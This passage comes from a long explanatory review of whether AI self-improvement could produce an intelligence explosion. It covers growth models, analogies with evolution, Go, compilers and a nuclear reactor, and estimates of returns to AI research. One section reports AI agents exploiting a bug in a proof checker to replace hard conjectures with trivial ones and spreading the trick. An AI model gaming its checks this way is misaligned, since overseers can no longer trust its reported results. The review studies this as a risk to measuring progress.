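Burtsev then adds a frontier at which research productivity falls to zero. As capability approaches it, σ rises without limit and R falls towards zero, so amplification always ends. His scenarios, which differ only in the value of a, place AGI halfway to the frontier and superintelligence four-fifths of the way there. The highest values of R in the table follow from his formula.

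| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nothing dramatic happens when R passes 1. Feedback that leaves R well below 1 still brings superintelligence about 22 years closer, and feedback that pushes R just above 1 cuts the gap between AGI and superintelligence from 72 years to 12.

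The dates are weak evidence about timing because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys, and he says that no direct estimates exist for a, how sharply research gets harder, or how quickly χ rises with capability. He also built the ceiling into the model, so its S-shaped curves are not evidence that one exists. He notes that a new research method could move the frontier outwards and start another period of amplification.

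His model also suggests that looking at companies one at a time could be misleading. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 on its own, so its gains would fade. If each also passes gains to the other at a strength of 0.4, through published research or shared tools, the combined R is 1.1 and gains grow across the pair.

### What might slow the loop

Genewein and colleagues consider how AI might progress from AGI to artificial superintelligence, a system more capable than large organisations of people. They expect obstacles to turn any hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before it became infinite, but say that nobody knows when the slowdown would begin. The possible obstacles they list include shortages of data, money and energy, limits to what neural networks can do, and research that keeps getting harder.

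They doubt that research getting harder would be enough to stop progress. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines hardware growth with better algorithms, rises about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same money could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year, matching the increase in researchers that sustaining Moore's law required over several decades. This calculation covers only thinking, and they accept that digital researchers would still have to wait for experiments and chip factories. These waits are an example of the minimum generation time that Ord describes.

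Another possible obstacle is the "abstraction barrier". Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, proposes that AI systems trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. According to the report, a model trained only on science from before Newton probably could not have reasoned its way to general relativity. If new concepts have to come from observing the physical world, the speed of experiments could limit the growth of intelligence. This is a hypothesis supported by a thought experiment, but researchers could test a version of it by training models on historical texts.

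Self-improvement also needs a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. In one study, AI agents working on difficult mathematical conjectures found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let them replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. If a self-improvement loop rewarded such results, scores could rise without any gain in ability. Checking superhuman work may be especially slow, since people could no longer compare it with their own.

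People might also slow the loop deliberately. Using the model without delays, Li and colleagues calculate how much research effort would have to move from improving capabilities to other work, such as safety, to turn singular growth into exponential growth. With their illustrative figures, the diverted share would have to be 47 per cent once capability had risen tenfold and 85 per cent once it had risen a thousandfold. Diverting a constant share would only postpone the point at which capability becomes infinite.

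## What analogies with evolution, Go, compilers and chain reactions support

The growth models don't determine the most important numbers, such as how sharply research gets harder as AI improves. Many forecasters have therefore argued from analogies, including the evolution of human intelligence, a program that taught itself Go, compilers that translate their own code, and the first nuclear reactor.

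### From chimpanzees to humans

Over about five million years, our ancestors' brains grew roughly fourfold, and our lineage went from living much like other apes to landing on the Moon. Yudkowsky treats natural selection as the effort that went into improving a mind, and the growth in human ability as the return on that effort. Because natural selection produced large returns without foresight, he expects AI systems that deliberately redesign themselves to do much better.

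He thinks most of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from how their brains work rather than their size, so the fourfold growth is weak evidence about the value of a bigger brain. His most secure conclusion is that human intelligence did not need a brain a hundred times as large. This counts against the view that each step up in intelligence always takes exponentially more hardware.

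He also argues that the returns did not fall steeply. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little, then when a mutation let the brain do the same work with less tissue, natural selection would have favoured a smaller brain that used less energy. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

Population genetics supports the same conclusion. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations if it does. With a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is about 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06 per cent and the time about 87,500 generations, or roughly two million years. If each improvement had helped much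 less than the one before, the evolution of intelligence would have almost stopped.

Both arguments use the number of offspring, rather than problems solved, as the measure of benefit. If people competed mainly with one another for mates, slightly cleverer people could have had many more children without having much more useful ability. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken the inference, but he thinks only a "baroque interpretation" of the evidence would show diminishing returns.

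Even if he is right, the evidence does not determine the shape of the curve. Let P be the total selection for intelligence so far, and suppose that intelligence is proportional to P^a. If an AI system replaced natural selection and improved itself at a rate proportional to its own intelligence, then

dP/dt = kP^a

This is the basic growth equation with a in place of r, so growth would be singular only if a were above 1. Yudkowsky judges that brain size grew linearly over time or somewhat faster. He adds that selection for intelligence probably strengthened, in which case strictly linear returns would be enough to explain the fossil record. That puts a close to 1, on the border between exponential and singular growth, and fossils are far too coarse a measure to distinguish the two.

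### Brains or culture

The economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky at length in late 2008. Luke Muehlhauser lists Hanson's reasons for doubting it, including the claim that people overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture. Sharing plausibly has a threshold, because knowledge accumulates once a species passes on more than it loses. A small difference between brains could therefore have had an enormous effect.

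According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain. He said evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his view. Henrich (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, also gives culture more weight than innate brainpower.

The great jump in human power may have happened because humans started to accumulate knowledge, a step a species can take only once. If so, there may be no second jump of the same kind, because AI systems that learn from human writing already have that knowledge.

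Yudkowsky considered this objection in 2013. He doubted that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He also suggested that people may be only just past the threshold for accumulating knowledge, since they pass it on slowly by speech and writing, while AI systems could copy whole skills. But he acknowledged that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to almost perfect. The printing press is evidence that better sharing can still bring large gains after the threshold. It also supports Hanson's view, because those gains came without any change in the brain.

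In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding gives the brain an even smaller role and also credits upright walking, vocal cords and skilled hands. All of these probably mattered, but none is enough alone. Parrots, for example, can form words but have never developed a language. The tests that compared apes with small children don't show how much each factor contributed, because the children were so young.

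The analogy also fails on competition. In notes on a conversation with Hanson, Open Philanthropy (2016) records that early humans could gain a decisive advantage because other species could neither copy their innovations nor trade with them. Later innovators, including the first farmers and industrialists, usually had rivals who could do both. Companies that develop AI are much more like these later innovators.

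### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over Hanson's side of the debate with a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his reply to the evolutionary argument. He argues that natural selection did not optimize chimpanzees for technology, science or culture, so a few simple changes could have made them much better at all three. It also could not favor traits because they would help distant descendants. When circumstances changed and those abilities became useful, they improved abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, work on usefulness all the time, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise without such jumps.

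One of the two difficulties *Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises is that culture may become valuable suddenly, whatever natural selection favours. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about 10 generations on average. At 95 per cent, it survives for about 20. Small gains in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more useful.

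Developers also overlook things. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want, and instead train on whatever is easy to measure. The post put only a 30 per cent chance on people continually pursuing every simple and powerful improvement to AI. A reply in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that such changes must have existed, because humans evolved, and that the real disagreement is over whether developers would miss them.

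This dispute is about how smooth progress would be, not how fast. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that Christiano's smooth take-off would still be much faster than mainstream forecasts predict. His reply weakens the case for a sudden jump but doesn't settle whether smooth growth would be exponential or faster.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope calls evolution "a very bad reference class" for AI training. A sharp left turn is a sudden jump in an AI system's capabilities. In evolution, genes change slightly from one generation to the next, while each brain starts from scratch and learns over billions of steps, and nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Once people could build on what the previous generation had learned, progress was bound to speed up suddenly. Developers do not train AI this way, so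 Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump.

His argument is persuasive about training, because a model keeps what it learns there, but less so about what AI systems learn afterwards. An agent that works out how to solve a hard problem often loses the lesson when its session ends, unless someone saves it. A reliable way to keep and combine such lessons could produce a smaller leap for much the same reason.

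### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. In 2017, its successor AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used its output to look ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so training the network to imitate the search made the next search stronger.

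In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky pointed out that no person could have reinvented Go alone and then beaten the world's masters. The limits of individual people, or of centuries of shared effort, therefore do not apply to machines. He asked why an "AGI Zero" could not overtake human reasoning and science in the same way. But he did not regard AlphaGo Zero as an AI that redesigned itself, since people wrote its learning method and the program never changed it. Its success is evidence that capability can grow quickly with a fixed method, but not that machines can keep finding better methods.

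Go's rules also determine the winner of every game with very little computation, and a simulated game is identical to a real one. Research has no rule that determines whether a question was worth asking, and experiments take time. If each experiment took an hour, 4.9 million of them would occupy a thousand machines for nearly seven months.

Since 2024, developers have applied a similar approach to language models, training them on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model had no worked solutions to imitate during this training, but it had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing.

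Parts of AI research can be scored automatically too, for example by measuring how fast a program runs. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and keeps those that do best in tests, had achieved a 23 per cent speedup in one calculation used to train the company's Gemini models. That shortened the whole training process by 1 per cent. The feedback loop was real, but the overall gain was small because that calculation was only a small share of the work.

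These results make Go a better guide to AI research than it was in 2017, at least for tasks that a computer can score quickly. They are weaker evidence about choosing research directions or judging outcomes that take months to arrive. Automated checks can also be unreliable, as when AI agents exploited a bug in a proof checker.

### A compiler that compiles itself

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers as an example to argue the opposite in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a machine can run, and a good one produces instructions that run fast. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own code.

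Suppose programmers write an excellent new compiler but have only a poor old one to translate it. The result produces fast programs but runs slowly itself. If they then use it to translate its own code, they get a version that both runs fast and produces fast programs. Doing this again brings no further improvement, because the same methods applied to the same code give the same instructions. GCC's developers use this fact to test GCC, a widely used compiler, by repeating the translation and checking that the last two versions match.

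In Chiang's compiler example, self-improvement stops almost at once because a compiler cannot invent a new method of translation. The example refutes the idea that any program applied to itself will keep improving. But Good's machine can by definition design better machines, so the analogy does not apply to it or to any other system that can do original research, unless such systems also run out of ideas.

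In a reply to Bostrom on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that "we are bad at making software to make more software". He thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities. That judgement looks much less plausible now that Anthropic says AI does much of the company's research.

Chiang also said that nobody knows how to raise their own IQ. Developers can edit an AI model, copy it and test a thousand variations, none of which people can do with their own brains. But a large neural network consists of billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, so an AI system might be no better than a person at finding improvements by inspecting itself. It could still help to train a better successor, because that requires knowledge of training methods rather than of its own workings.

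Chiang thinks self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. De Vries mostly agrees in *Until Its Time Comes*, but adds the qualifier "left to their own devices" to the claim that computers won't make themselves smarter. AI systems that work alongside researchers are already part of civilisation's self-improvement, so they could speed it up even if Chiang is right.

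### The first nuclear reactor

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to explain how a small change can determine whether a chain reaction dies out or explodes. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If AI improvements behaved the same way, k would be the number of further improvements that each one made possible.

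When k is below 1, a burst of neutrons dies out, but with a steady supply from outside, the total settles at 1/(1 − k) times what it would be without multiplication. That is ten times at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99. By analogy, AI could greatly multiply human research even if it couldn't sustain progress alone. As Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in stages, the neutron level rose and settled each time. After the last pull, k was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

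That slow pace depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge late, from the decay of fragments of split atoms. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the other neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. As in Burtsev's model, crossing the threshold does not by itself make growth fast. Yudkowsky's fast scenario therefore requires an AI system to benefit from its improvements without waiting for new chip factories.

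The comparison fails because k hardly changed during the half-hour experiment, whereas research uses up the easiest ideas, so AI could start above the threshold and soon fall below it. The comparison could also understate AI's growth, since an AI system might work around obstacles in its way, while uranium does not push a control rod back out. Yudkowsky says he does not intend an argument by analogy here, and the reactor provides no estimate of k for AI.

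### Choosing a reference class

When forecasters use history in this way, their answers depend largely on which reference class they choose, meaning the set of past cases they consider similar enough to predict the new one.

| Forecaster | Past cases | What they suggest for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The evolution of human intelligence | An explosion |
| Hanson | The arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry | Much faster exponential growth, doubling every week to month |
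| Kurzweil | Moore's law | Growth that continues the trend in computing |
| Ramez Naam | Large technology companies | Growth that slows with size |
| Chollet | Science | Linear progress |

Naam, a software engineer whom Vinding quotes, chose Intel as his example because its engineers use the company's chips to design better ones, yet Intel's growth has slowed. Yudkowsky also mentions an online critic who classed the whole subject with "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have a success rate of zero.

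Yudkowsky objects that past cases are a good guide only when the new case closely resembles them, as one year's Christmas shopping resembles the last. He takes the disagreement over which past cases to use as a sign that people are extrapolating too far. His objection also applies to his own analogy with human evolution, which differs from AI research in what it selects for, how it passes on knowledge and how long it takes.

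Analogies are most reliable for showing that something can happen, since one real case is enough. Human evolution is a counterexample to any argument that would also rule out people being far more capable than chimpanzees, and the compiler is a counterexample to any argument that self-improvement must always continue. An analogy makes an explosion plausible only if the same causes operate in AI. That is uncertain for human evolution as long as nobody knows how much of the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans came from culture. For Go, it is true only where research has a fast and reliable way to score results.

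None of these analogies can establish how fast self-improvement would proceed. Yudkowsky's own estimate of the time from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence ranges from seconds to years. Fermi could calculate that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium because he understood how its materials released and absorbed neutrons.

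## Measured returns to AI research

For AI research, the nearest equivalent of Fermi's multiplication factor is λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Fully automated research would accelerate only if this ratio exceeded 1. Because nobody can observe fully automated research yet, economists estimate the ratio from research done by people and assume that it would stay about the same after AI systems took over.

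### Estimates from past research

The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026) cites figures for both in language models in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard halved about every 8.4 months, so efficiency doubled 1.43 times a year. Since late 2022, staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a λ/β of about 1.15.

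Either rate is uncertain enough to move λ/β across 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which gives values of λ/β from 2.15 down to 0.68. Whose work is counted matters even more. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year, and dividing by that rate gives 4.8. The efficiency and staff figures also cover different years.

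Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried more careful statistical methods in *Estimating Idea Production* but could not remove such problems. Researchers rarely know whose work to count as research effort. For a chess program, it could be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrower group often grows far faster. An analysis can also leave out another cause of progress, such as more computing power for experiments.

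Even a long record may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data that Bloom and colleagues had used on productivity across the US economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. As a result, the 67 years of data were about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations would be. The best fit put λ/β at about 0.25. But when Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 random resamplings of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that extra research slowed progress. They concluded that the data were only weak evidence that this measure of research effort had affected productivity at all.

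Steady growth can still reveal the ratio of λ to β, but forecasting speed requires both numbers. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, infinitely many doublings would take about 15 times as long as the first doubling. Halving both numbers would leave the ratio at 1.2 but increase the total to about 29 times as long.

For software, Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a chess program updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Doubling the program's speed raises its rating by about 99 Elo points, so they counted a gain of that size as a doubling of efficiency. In a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson gathered estimates for several other kinds of software, many of them by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The table combines these with later figures that Tadepalli lists.

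| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition (three estimates) | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 3.6 at the widest |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Checking whether logical conditions can all be true | 3.5 | – |
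| Algorithms in general | 4 | – |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1, and it does so narrowly. Language models are the most relevant field, since automated AI researchers will probably be language models or systems developed from them. The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. Eth and Davidson obtained it by dividing a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and they advised treating it with extra caution.

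Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement, since most of the studies measure only reductions in the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard. They thought that running models faster and making better use of finished ones might double λ/β, and that entirely new abilities might double it again. Their best guess was therefore about 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. No measurement supports the size of any of these adjustments, and the cut for fixed hardware also depends on an unresolved dispute about computing power.

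### Researchers without experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. They treat research effort, F, as the product of two inputs, computing power K and labour L:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort rises with computing power fixed and γ = 1/2.

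| Number of researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as many | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.00 times | 32 times | 266 times |

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only the usual condition that λ/β exceed 1. If σ equals 1, λ/β has to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 in this example. If σ is below 1, research effort has a fixed ceiling, however many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find over time, in which case a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

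They estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. If computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs should use σ per cent more of it per employee. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, when they counted all research computing power as the input. A value that high means that labour can easily replace computing power.

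Measuring experiments at the scale of the largest models reversed the answer. The input here is research computing power divided by the computing power used for training, which is roughly the number of full-scale experiments a company can run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

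Both versions are based on the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which is what we would expect if it could replace staff. But their models grew so fast that the price of one full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Measured that way, companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, so they probably could not do without it.

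The dispute is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Eth and Davidson argued that better algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, so the number of full-scale experiments does not change. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size would allow a thousand times as many, but this gain would come only once. The bottleneck would keep easing only if AI researchers kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

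The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research computing power, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing power used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true share was constant but different, their estimates of σ would not change. If it varied over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be badly wrong. Because of this assumption, training computing power also appears on both sides of the second regression, which makes its close fit to the data less impressive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. The definitions may differ, but the gap shows that outsiders know little about how much computing power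 companies use for research.

In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from better algorithms more directly by retraining older language-model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the results to the largest models. By Tadepalli's account, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depended on scale. The remaining gain of about 2.6-fold amounts to a doubling every eight years instead of every eight months. If better algorithms mostly help in bigger models, a fixed stock of computers would prevent most of the progress counted in earlier estimates of λ/β.

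Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computing power. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, then have no effect until T increases. But they also suggest that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up so quickly. Researchers who expected no increase in computing power would look for different improvements, as university laboratories with small budgets already do, but past data cannot show how many they would find.

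AI companies could investigate the question themselves. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

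Because the standard model represents better software only as a larger number of AI researchers, it also assumes that enough poor researchers can replace any good one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

An experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, supports his objection. METR let AI agents spend money on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress more or less stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour, which costs an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup, fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, but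 they suggest that more attempts by the same system soon stop helping.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Doing an already automated task better counts as a gain in efficiency. The tasks complement one another, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, L human researchers could produce at most

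L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how far one research task can make up for another. If tasks cannot make up for one another at all (σ = 0), automating half of them at most doubles research output, and automating 90 per cent raises it at most tenfold. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limits are about six-fold and 370-fold.

An explosion needs gains in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that only people can do still hold up research. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli therefore calculates how many times each doubling of research effort doubles AI labour (the efficiency returns) and the human-imposed limit (the capability returns). Both returns have to exceed 1, and the lower one eventually determines whether progress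 accelerates.

To estimate efficiency, he pooled four measures. The most relevant to the model is the decline in computing power required to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, which implies a 3.2-fold gain each year. Including estimates of slower gains in training language and image models lowered the figure to 2.5-fold. Staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the estimated efficiency returns were 1.07.

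He measured capability by METR's time horizon, the time skilled humans need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Longer horizons let AI take over longer tasks, so he used METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work consists of tasks of each length. He concluded that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the growth due to more computing power, he put the capability returns at 3.45. He then ran 200,000 simulations, varying every input within the range of the published evidence.

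| | Main estimate | 95 per cent of simulations | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 per cent |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49 per cent |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. Efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The efficiency returns would be 1.36 if estimated from the science-test figure alone, but 0.1 if estimated from the part of past progress that did not depend on scale.

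The capability estimate is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. The figure of 60 per cent comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than an hour cuts it to 30 per cent. Nobody has measured how far research tasks can substitute for one another (σ), so Tadepalli took his value of 0.61 from a model of automation across the economy. The capability returns would stay above 1 if the figure were 30 per cent or if σ were zero, but would fall to about 0.54 if both were true.

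The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which is the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Even if both returns were above 1, a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion. But the model could also underestimate acceleration, because if AI systems had much better judgement than any person about which research to pursue, the model could represent this only as a gain in efficiency.

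### One turn of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues' two figures, the 15 per cent gain in research productivity that each point of AI capability has to bring and the 9 per cent it has brought on average, come from a short calculation. The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. They multiply three numbers:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained as efficiency rises)

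Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1. The first, the returns to research, is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The third is set at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate, the second therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Suppose a model gains one ECI point, which raises research effort by 15 per cent. With returns of 1, efficiency eventually rises by about 15 per cent too. That adds 0.15 × 6.5, or roughly one more ECI point, about the same as the initial gain.

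The 9 per cent figure is based on data from Anthropic. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded, whereas 15 per cent a point would have produced a ninefold gain.

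Multiplying 9 per cent by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6. Because this is below 1, the loop amplifies progress but cannot sustain it on its own. If the strength stayed at 0.6 and the computing power for training did not grow, growth in staff and experiments would in the long run produce about 2.5 times as much progress as without AI's help.

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain, and a gain in productivity at human tasks overstates the gain in research, which also needs computing power. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would imply about 4 per cent per point and a loop strength of about 0.3.

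But the loop could be much stronger today than its average over the 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They have not measured its current value.

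The threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because some cover only a model's initial training and others cover everything developers do to improve it. The table changes only this growth rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Growth in efficiency each year | Returns to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
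|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42 per cent |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold (the estimate they used) | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

With the fastest estimate, 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year, because AI companies have begun to use far more computing power to run AI systems that do research. That would lower the returns and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to this use. The value of 6.5 is also a guess. It is based on how more computing power affects ECI scores, and assumes that better algorithms have the same effect, which Gundlach's results call into question. The calculation is more reliable as a guide to which numbers matter than as evidence that the loop is still below 1.

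### What the companies report

Nearly all the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for its 2025 models. According to the companies' safety reports, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but do poorly at complex debugging.

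OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably finds the work useful, but the figure measures how much computing power the models use rather than what they achieve, and the share may have started near zero. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, because AI can write more code than a project needs.

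People can report that a tool makes them more productive when it makes them less productive. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks, with AI tools allowed on about half of them. The tools reduced their productivity, at a time when many programmers said AI was helping them. Much better tools have appeared since, so the trial is poor evidence about AI's effect in 2026, but it is a good reason to run similar trials inside AI companies.

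Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most systematic of the companies' measures. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the time people spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had taken it over. It has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. Chan and colleagues' figure of 26 per cent for the share of work that AI did with only high-level supervision comes from this index.

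Tadepalli's formula gives an idea of how much that could speed up research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work without human help, and unlimited AI labour were available for it, research output would rise by at most 35 per cent if tasks could not substitute for one another. At his preferred value for how well they can substitute, output would at most slightly more than double. The limit rises steeply as the remaining human share shrinks. At 80 per cent automation, it would be a fivefold increase under the first assumption and a 60-fold increase under the second.

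## Whether the data can show which curve AI is on

Estimates of the loop's strength are too uncertain to show whether self-improvement can sustain itself. A more direct approach is to plot AI capability against time. Several researchers have done this with records that start in 2019 or later, but curves that diverge widely in later years fit those records about equally well.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

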